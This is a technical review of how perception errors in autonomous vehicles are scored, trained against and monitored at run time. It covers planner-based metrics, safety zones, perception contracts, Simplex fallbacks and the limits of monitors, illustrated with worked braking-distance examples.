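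Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded nuScenes scenes. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The standard nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked in opposite order. In 79% of 730 responses, people judged the detection with the worse PKL score to be more dangerous. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition, but the respondents were not experts, and some left comments suggesting that they had misunderstood the task.

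A large change of plan can be harmless. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) give the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. A slight change of course, however, can make the car hit a real cone. Li and Yang therefore measure how an error changes the planner's own estimate of the costs.

In one example, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 and hard braking a penalty of 5. The cone is at the side of the road, so driving on carries no penalty and is better than braking by 5. Perception places the cone in the car's path, which makes driving on appear worse than braking by 5. The error therefore shifts the comparison by 10. If perception had placed the cone on the opposite side of the road instead, the position error would have been larger but the comparison would not have changed.

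The main objection to such scores is that they depend on a particular planner. If engineers raise the braking car's threshold from 27 m to 35 m, a miss at 33 m starts to change the plan, so the detector's score changes even though the detector is the same. The engineers then have to recompute every score, and companies with different planners can't compare results. Li and Yang accept that scores are comparable only under the same planner, which engineers must verify first.

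I think this dependence is partly a strength, because the danger of an error depends on what the planner does with it. Recomputing the scores is also quick once the detections are saved. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, computing the offline scores took about four minutes, while a driving test of one detector took three days.

A more serious problem is that the planner-based scores in that study predicted collisions less well than average precision did. Collisions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average distance between the two planned paths and 0.65 with the distance between their endpoints. The same planner produced these paths and drove the car, so a mismatch between planners cannot explain the result. The study did not test PKL itself.

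### Counting only objects that the car could hit

A score can also leave out objects that pose no threat. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, define a safety zone as

{ joint states of both vehicles from which some allowed actions lead to a collision within time T }

T is the time the car needs to react and stop. The zone is computed with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but here neither vehicle tries to avoid the other. An object is outside the zone only if it and the car could not collide even if both drivers steered towards each other. The zone therefore includes every dangerous object, as long as the limits on speed, steering and acceleration are right, but it also includes many harmless ones.

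The simpler alternative is a circle with radius

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + an allowance for vehicle size

For the braking car, with 0.1 s between frames, the first two terms again give 27 m. But a circle applies the same distance to cars driving away and cars approaching, and it may exclude a fast vehicle approaching from further away.

Topan and colleagues tested the zone only on false detections and left missed objects to future work. They asked which false detections could make the car brake unnecessarily at more than 3.5 m/s². Of 4,644 false detections by one nuScenes detector, 35 were in the safety zone and 305 in the circle. A follow-up, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, describes the original zones as typically larger than necessary and refines them by splitting them by manoeuvre.

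Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do score missed objects, by the hardest braking that would have been necessary while the object was missing. For an object moving at constant speed, this is

closing speed² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 s, detector A's misses require braking of at most 3.7 m/s², just below the "critical" level of 4 m/s². Detector B's misses require braking up to the cap of 10 m/s². For false detections, the measure is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by its duration. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint detector produced more false cars than a rival system (40,172 against 36,239) but a third less unnecessary braking, because its false cars disappeared sooner.

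Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the critical thresholds. Even the number above the thresholds overstates the danger, since about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path. The method does not use lanes or maps, so it can rate an oncoming car on the other side of the road as critical. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying safety.

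*EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because a lane error can change which objects matter. The score in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on the uncertain movements of road users such as pedestrians.

### Boxes that are too far away

Ordinary IoU is 0.8 whether the detector places the box 0.5 m too near or 0.5 m too far, although only placing it too far can make the car brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the parts of an object that are closer to the car. With the paper's usual setting, for a vehicle centred 10 m ahead, the box that is too near scores about 0.84 and the one that is too far scores about 0.76.

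The choice of IoU measure can change which improvements look worthwhile. Adding roadside sensors to a car's lidar raised the mAP from 57.0% to 67.5% with ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% with weighted IoU. The roadside sensors helped find more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

A related score checks whether the box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object. Combined with the nuScenes detection score, it had a correlation of 0.93 with collisions in simulation, compared with 0.70 for mAP. Schreier and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.90 for average precision, so how well a score predicts collisions depends on the detectors and the driving system.

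### Training on the risk of an error

Engineers can use the same idea to train the network. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, add a risk term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary error + λ × ρ(s, ε)

Here ρ(s, ε) is the expected future cost of making error ε in state s, if later errors follow an assumed error model, and λ is the weight on the risk. A stricter version averages only over the worst outcomes.

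Suppose an obstacle is 26 m from a car that brakes when its estimate of the distance falls below 27 m. Estimates of 24 m and 28 m have the same squared error of 4, but only the second causes a crash. If the loss adds a crash penalty of 1, weighted by λ = 10, to the squared error, the losses are 4 and 14, so training favours the 24 m estimate.

The risk function also shows where more training images would help most. Corso and colleagues weight each state by the difference between the risk under the worst error and the risk under no error. At 10 m and 20 m/s, the braking car crashes whatever the network estimates, so the weight is zero. The weight is high around 26 m, where a correct estimate can still prevent the crash.

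They tested both ideas on a camera system that detects other aircraft, using 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. Choosing the training images by risk reduced these near-collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. Adding the risk term alone helped only slightly, and using both reduced them by 37%. The method assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which excludes systems with tracking, and it does not guarantee safety.

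Liao and colleagues used their weighted overlap to train SparseDrive, a network that handles both perception and planning. On nuScenes, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the network's detection score also fell, by one percentage point. As with the estimators of Al Makdah and colleagues, the most accurate version was not the safest. The scenes were recorded, so other vehicles could not react to the car.

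### From a hazard to a limit on errors

None of these scores determines how good perception has to be. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, requires car makers to show that performance shortcomings, including those in perception, pose no unreasonable risk even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements on the AI components and evidence that the components meet them.

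Salay and colleagues propose a way to derive such requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They use a left turn to explain the idea:

1. **Describe the hazard.** The car is waiting to turn left and starts while an oncoming car is too close to stop.
2. **Find the errors that cause it.** The detector may miss the oncoming car for several frames or misjudge its position or speed. Analysis and simulation show which sequences of errors would start the turn.
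3. **Split up the crash probability.** It is the probability of the situation, times the probability of a dangerous error sequence in that situation, times the probability that the sequence leads to a crash.
4. **Separate the conditions.** Rain and a reflective oncoming car, for example, each get their own error rate.
5. **Set a limit for single frames.** Engineers calculate how often the detector may make the relevant error in each condition.

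The paper gives no figures for the left turn, so suppose that engineers accept one such crash in ten million kilometres, that the situation arises every 10 km, and that a dangerous sequence always causes a crash. The sequence must then occur in no more than one turn in a million. Suppose also that the sequence is five misses in a row. If rain causes each miss independently, the detector can miss the car in up to 6.3% of frames. If a reflective surface makes the detector miss either all five frames or none, the limit falls to 0.0001% of frames.

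To test the detector, engineers take frames from the same situation and condition and count only the relevant error, so missing a parked car at the roadside does not affect the result. After retraining the network, they need to repeat only these measurements. A new planner can change which error sequences are dangerous, so they would also have to redo the analysis.

Salay and colleagues carried out the full calculation for the stopped car ahead, with the 14 missed frames described earlier. They assumed one stopped car every 500 m and got an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which allows about one crash every 5,000 km. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of cases but account for 89% of the limit, mainly because the test set had only 67 crowded frames. If it had as many crowded frames as uncrowded ones and the measured miss rate stayed the same, the limit would fall to less than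 an eighth of its value.

The total also needs an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

### Comparison with contract violations

The contract violation rate is the share of frames in which the estimate lies outside M(x). With a threshold of 27 m, detector A never violates the braking car's largest contract, which sets no limit at 27 m or more. Detector B violates it in every frame from 26 m onwards.

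Full conformance to a correct contract implies safety, but perfect average precision does not. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a box for a 4.5 m car can be almost 0.8 m too far away and still count as correct. If that car is 26.5 m ahead and the network estimates 27.2 m, the car behind it waits another frame before braking and can no longer stop in time.

When violations occur, their rate is harder to interpret. An approach from 100 m has 50 frames, and a violation in one of them (2%), at 26 m, is enough for a crash. In the system that Salay and colleagues analysed, 13 missed frames would have been harmless, but a contract that requires a detection in every frame would count 13 violations. Their measure, the rate of dangerous sequences, is closer to the actual risk, but calculating it from single frames requires an assumption about how misses depend on each other. The violation rate also doesn't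 measure severity, since an estimate just outside the contract counts as much as a missed obstacle. To decide which violations to fix first, engineers could rank them by how much braking each would require.

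## Detecting contract violations at run time and switching to a fallback

Checking an estimate against a perception contract requires the true state, but a vehicle in operation has only the estimate. If the braking car's network reports 40 m when the obstacle is 26 m away, the report looks exactly like a correct reading of 40 m. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that many other monitors don't have this problem because they can read the state they check.

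Perception estimates can be compared with the truth at a site with its own instruments. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, flew a quadcopter in a room where a motion-capture system tracked its position. They had measured the landing pad's position beforehand, so they could compare every camera estimate of it with the true value. A monitor at such a site can stop the vehicle at the first violation. Recordings from the site also show how well a monitor without access to the truth would have detected violations, at least in the conditions that occurred there.

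### From the estimate back to the true state

A contract M gives the allowed estimates for each true state. Its inverse, or preimage, gives the possible true states for each estimate:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. Suppose the braking car's contract allows errors of up to 10%. An estimate of 33 m means the obstacle is between 33 / 1.1 = 30 m and 33 / 0.9 = 36.7 m away. To be safe, the controller can act on the shortest possible distance. A controller built for perfect perception brakes at 27 m, so if it receives y / 1.1 instead of the estimate y, it brakes once y falls to 29.7 m. This is the threshold that the contract requires anyway, and the controller needs no redesign to meet it.

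The contract's inverse, which gives the true states that allow a given estimate, reveals some violations but not all. If the contract covers distances up to 100 m and the network reports 500 m, no true state allows that estimate, so the network must have violated the contract. Comparing frames reveals more violations. After an estimate of 33 m, the obstacle should be 28 to 34.7 m away at the next frame. If the network then reports 40 m, which implies a true distance of 36.4 to 44.4 m, at least one of the two estimates violated the contract. But if the network reports 42, 40 and 38 m while the true distances are 28, 26 and 24 m, the estimates are consistent with each other, so the comparison misses the violations and the car keeps driving.

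For a 10% bound, finding the inverse takes one division. For more complicated contracts, *Refining Perception Contracts* calls finding the inverse the key challenge in using them at run time. Sun and colleagues avoid the calculation by training a small network to learn the inverse from 5,000 recorded estimates with known true positions. For each new estimate, the network returns an ellipsoid that should contain the landing pad. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad and also large ones, since an ellipsoid that filled the whole room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help locate it.

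The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm at the pad. If the ellipsoid fit in a box that size, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew to the edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that acted on every estimate failed in nine of ten.

The ellipsoids missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. (This doesn't quite match the paper's figure of about 300 measurements per test, since one miss in 300 would be 0.33%.) Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag, the miss rate rose to as much as 11.05%. The network received no information about the lag, so it could not enlarge the ellipsoids to match.

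The 0.19% is also an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid. If some small ellipsoids are wrong, measuring repeatedly gives the quadcopter more chances to get a wrong one.

### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues use a learned inverse in a simulated cruise control that follows another car and stays in its lane. Their network has random weights, so running it several times on the same estimate gives a range of possible states. The system picks the riskiest of those in the invariant R and gives the controller the observation that perfect perception would deliver in that state.

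The safety theorem requires that states can be ranked by risk, so that any action that keeps the system in R from one state also keeps it in R from any less risky state. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is among the possible ones, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's action is safe for the chosen state and therefore also for the true state.

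The test combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but in only nine with the real detectors, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe. In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

In the remaining 12 scenarios (27%), the logged true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so the theorem did not apply. On separate test data, this happened for 8.8% of the estimates. The learned set probably does not fully explain the failures, because nine of the 12 involved the same steering controller, while another controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with the same learned set.

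The required ranking may not exist either. Distance to the car ahead can be ranked, because a closer car is riskier and braking for a near car is also safe if the car is further away. For steering, Miao and colleagues give distance from the lane's centre as an example of a risk measure. But cars at the left and right edges are equally far from the centre and have to steer in opposite directions, so if the estimate allows both positions, the safe action for one is dangerous for the other.

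### Indirect signs of an error

Other monitors look for signs that something is wrong, without trying to work out the true state.

A monitor can detect some perception errors by comparing sensors. If the camera measures 40 m to an object and the radar measures 26 m to the same object, at least one is wrong, although two sensors alone can't show which. The comparison misses the error if both sensors make the same mistake. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) extends such checks to systems with many interacting modules and calculates an upper limit on how many faulty modules the checks can detect.

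**Consistency over time.** *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks the output of object detectors and trackers against rules written in a temporal logic. For example, a rule might require that a car in the middle of the image not vanish in the next frame. A network that never detects the car does not break this rule.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs images badly if they are unlike those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is also unfamiliar to the perception network.

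In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) monitor the assumptions of a safety proof. They use a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and correct these estimates using recorded runs. If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them, so 90% and 80% give a combined confidence of 72%.

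The tests used the mountain car and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and whose fin sometimes gets stuck. One monitor checked whether the system was in, or had started from, a state that the proof covers, and the other checked whether its recent movements fitted the model. In comparisons of one moment from a safe run with one from an unsafe run, the product of the two monitors' outputs was higher for the safe run 78% of the time for the mountain car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. For the better single monitor, the figures were 70% and 80%.

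Multiplying the confidence in each assumption treats the assumptions as independent. If they tend to fail together, the product underestimates the confidence that both hold, which is safe when the proof needs both. With redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough, assuming independence makes the confidence too high, which is dangerous.

### Unfamiliar input and dangerous input

An unfamiliar image can still give an accurate estimate, and an inaccurate estimate can be harmless, as with a 5 m error at 80 m. An alarm in either case stops the car unnecessarily. When an assumption monitored by Ruchkin and colleagues was violated, only 18% of mountain-car runs and 6% of underwater runs were still safe, so violations were closely tied to danger. Monitors that check only the input have no such link to the safety proof.

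*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains, and how often the monitor needlessly interrupts the system. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied these measures to five monitors of a YOLOv5 detector on about 2,300 driving images. Four of the monitors used facts such as weather, time of day and brightness to predict whether the detector would miss an object, and the fifth raised alarms at random. The percentages below are derived from the 2025 paper's scores. A "hazardous" miss is a missed car directly ahead.

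| Monitor | Misses caught | False alarms per 100 images | Hazardous misses caught | False alarms per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 24 | 40% | 43 |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 21 | 38% | 39 |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21 | 23% | 40 |
| Neural network | 7% | 5 | 85% | 77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1 | 0% | 3 |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but a monitor that raised the alarm at random in 77% of images would also catch about 77% of them. The fuzzy rules, the paper's own method, rarely interrupted the system but caught no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor had little left to improve because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector did worst. The percentages are also rough, since there were only about ten hazardous misses. Even so, weather and brightness seem to be poor predictors of which car the detector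 will miss.

### Main controller, monitor and fallback

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, describes what to do with an alarm. A main controller drives the vehicle and may be too complex to verify. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to prove it safe. The monitor lets the main controller carry out an action u only if the fallback could still take over afterwards:

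f(x, u) is in R_F

where R_F is the set of states from which the fallback keeps the vehicle safe. For the braking car, the fallback is full braking and R_F is the familiar invariant d ≥ v²/16, so at 20 m/s the car may continue for one more frame at 27 m from the obstacle but not at 26 m.

This condition refers to the true state. If perception fails, the car also needs room for the distance it travels before the monitor detects the failure. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m during a detection delay of 0.5 s, so it has to be at least 25 + 10 = 35 m from the obstacle when the failure begins. If the failure begins at 30 m, the car starts to brake at 20 m and hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. To be safe whenever the failure begins, the car's normal braking threshold has to rise from 27 m to 37 m. Slowing to 15 m/s reduces the total distance needed for detection and braking from 35 m to about 22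 m.

A faster monitor needs less room but usually raises more false alarms. At ten frames per second, if 1% of harmless frames look suspicious and the monitor reacts to every one, the car brakes unnecessarily about every ten seconds. Waiting for five suspicious frames in a row takes half a second and almost eliminates these false alarms, unless their cause persists from frame to frame.

### Keeping a fallback plan ready

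Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) use it to compute two plans at once. The normal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain available when the network fails, and it must reach a recovery set, where the vehicle can stay safe without the network. For a drone, this could be the set of states in which it has landed.

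Both plans begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle continues with the rest of the fallback plan, which it computed while perception still worked. The fallback plan must succeed for every disturbance and for every estimation error up to a fixed bound. The proof also requires the alarm to come no later than the first error outside that bound, so it does not allow any detection delay.

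To set the alarm level, they record runs with known ground truth. From each run in which perception fails, they take the monitor's score at the moment when the error first exceeds the bound, and apply conformal prediction to these scores. The probability of missing a failure is then at most

δ + 1 / (n + 1)

where δ is a limit that the engineers choose and n is the number of recorded failures. A total of 5% requires at least 20 failures. This guarantee holds if the mix of conditions stays the same and the final controller drove the recorded runs, with a monitor that knew the truth and triggered the fallback at the right moment.

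The test used a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the runway's centreline. Its network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the runs also included rain, snow and darkness. The monitor's score came from an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the monitor kept the rate of missed failures within every chosen limit in 900 test runs. At a limit of 5%, it raised almost no alarms in runs without a perception failure.

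With the limit set to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. In the rest, stopping was unnecessary. Once the fallback has taken over, the system can't return to normal operation.

### A lidar check with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to missed obstacles. It lists four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that have public investigation reports. In each crash, the system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

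In this design, neural detectors guide the car, and a much simpler algorithm checks lidar data for obstacles. If it finds an obstacle that the detectors missed and that the car might hit, the car takes corrective action. The algorithm does not need to classify the obstacle. It goes through each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up and calculates the slope from one point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the start of an obstacle.

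Because the algorithm is this simple, Bansal and colleagues can prove which obstacles it detects. On flat ground and without measurement noise, it finds every upright obstacle that at least two beams in a column hit. One of the lidars in the paper has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart at a distance of 30 m, so the algorithm is certain to find an upright obstacle at that distance if it is at least 34 cm high and wide enough for the beams to hit. Engineers can calculate a safe maximum speed from such distances and the car's braking rate.

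### What no monitor can decide

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the Simplex arrangement to monitors without access to the true state. The monitor allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the observations. If no action qualifies, the fallback takes over. Under the 10% contract, the braking car may drive on when the estimate is 33 m, because the obstacle is at least 30 m away, but not when the estimate is 29 m, because the obstacle may be only 26.4 m away.

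They also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose the obstacle is either 40 m away, where driving on is safe, or 26 m away, where it is not. Let α be the probability that the monitor wrongly lets the car drive on at 26 m, and β the probability that it wrongly stops the car at 40 m. The number δ now measures how well the available data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

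α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on the data, so its probability of letting the car drive on can differ between the two cases by at most δ. If δ is 0.3 and the engineers accept an α of 1%, the monitor has to stop the car needlessly in at least 69% of the cases in which the obstacle is 40 m away. A better decision rule can't lower this minimum, but another sensor can, by raising δ.

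The monitor has more chances to accept a dangerous action if the main controller can propose a new one after each refusal. If the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each dangerous action, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten such proposals and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the full set of safe actions before looking at any proposal.

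If that calculation involves no chance, the probability of an accident during a run is at most

Γ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the set of possible states, and η covers the remaining risks, such as a fallback that does not work as designed. If the set is computed by inverting a perception contract, Γ is at most the probability that the network violates the contract at some point during the run.

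### When the fallback fails too

A fallback is of little use if whatever caused the contract violation also disables the fallback. Sinha and colleagues assume that the measurements it needs are always exact. This is plausible for the taxiing aircraft, because the fallback needs only the speed, which encoders inside the aircraft measure. The lidar check of Bansal and colleagues is more vulnerable to weather. They estimate that a lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog, so a range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m or 0.75 m, while the braking car needs 25 m to stop. In dense fog, the algorithm would detect nothing with their example lidar, because it needs a beam that reaches the ground in front of the obstacle, and the nearest beam reaches the ground 6.7 m ahead, beyond the lidar's range.

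Even full braking, which needs no sensor, is not entirely independent of perception failures, because rain can make the network fail and also make the road slippery. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration to 6 m/s², the car needs 43 m to stop instead of 35 m, including a detection delay of 0.5 s.

Stopping may also be dangerous. A car that brakes fully on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that stops on a runway is safe only if no other aircraft is about to use that runway. The safety proof for the taxiing aircraft covers the risk of leaving the runway but not the risk from other traffic.

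A drone's safe fallback depends on where it is. In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone lost its vision while landing, and its fallback was to climb. In another, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and continued only after finding a safe path to one on the far side. When a planner looked for a fallback only after vision failed, the drone came down on the road. However, the successful drone had the road's location and received an immediate signal from the simulation when its vision failed.
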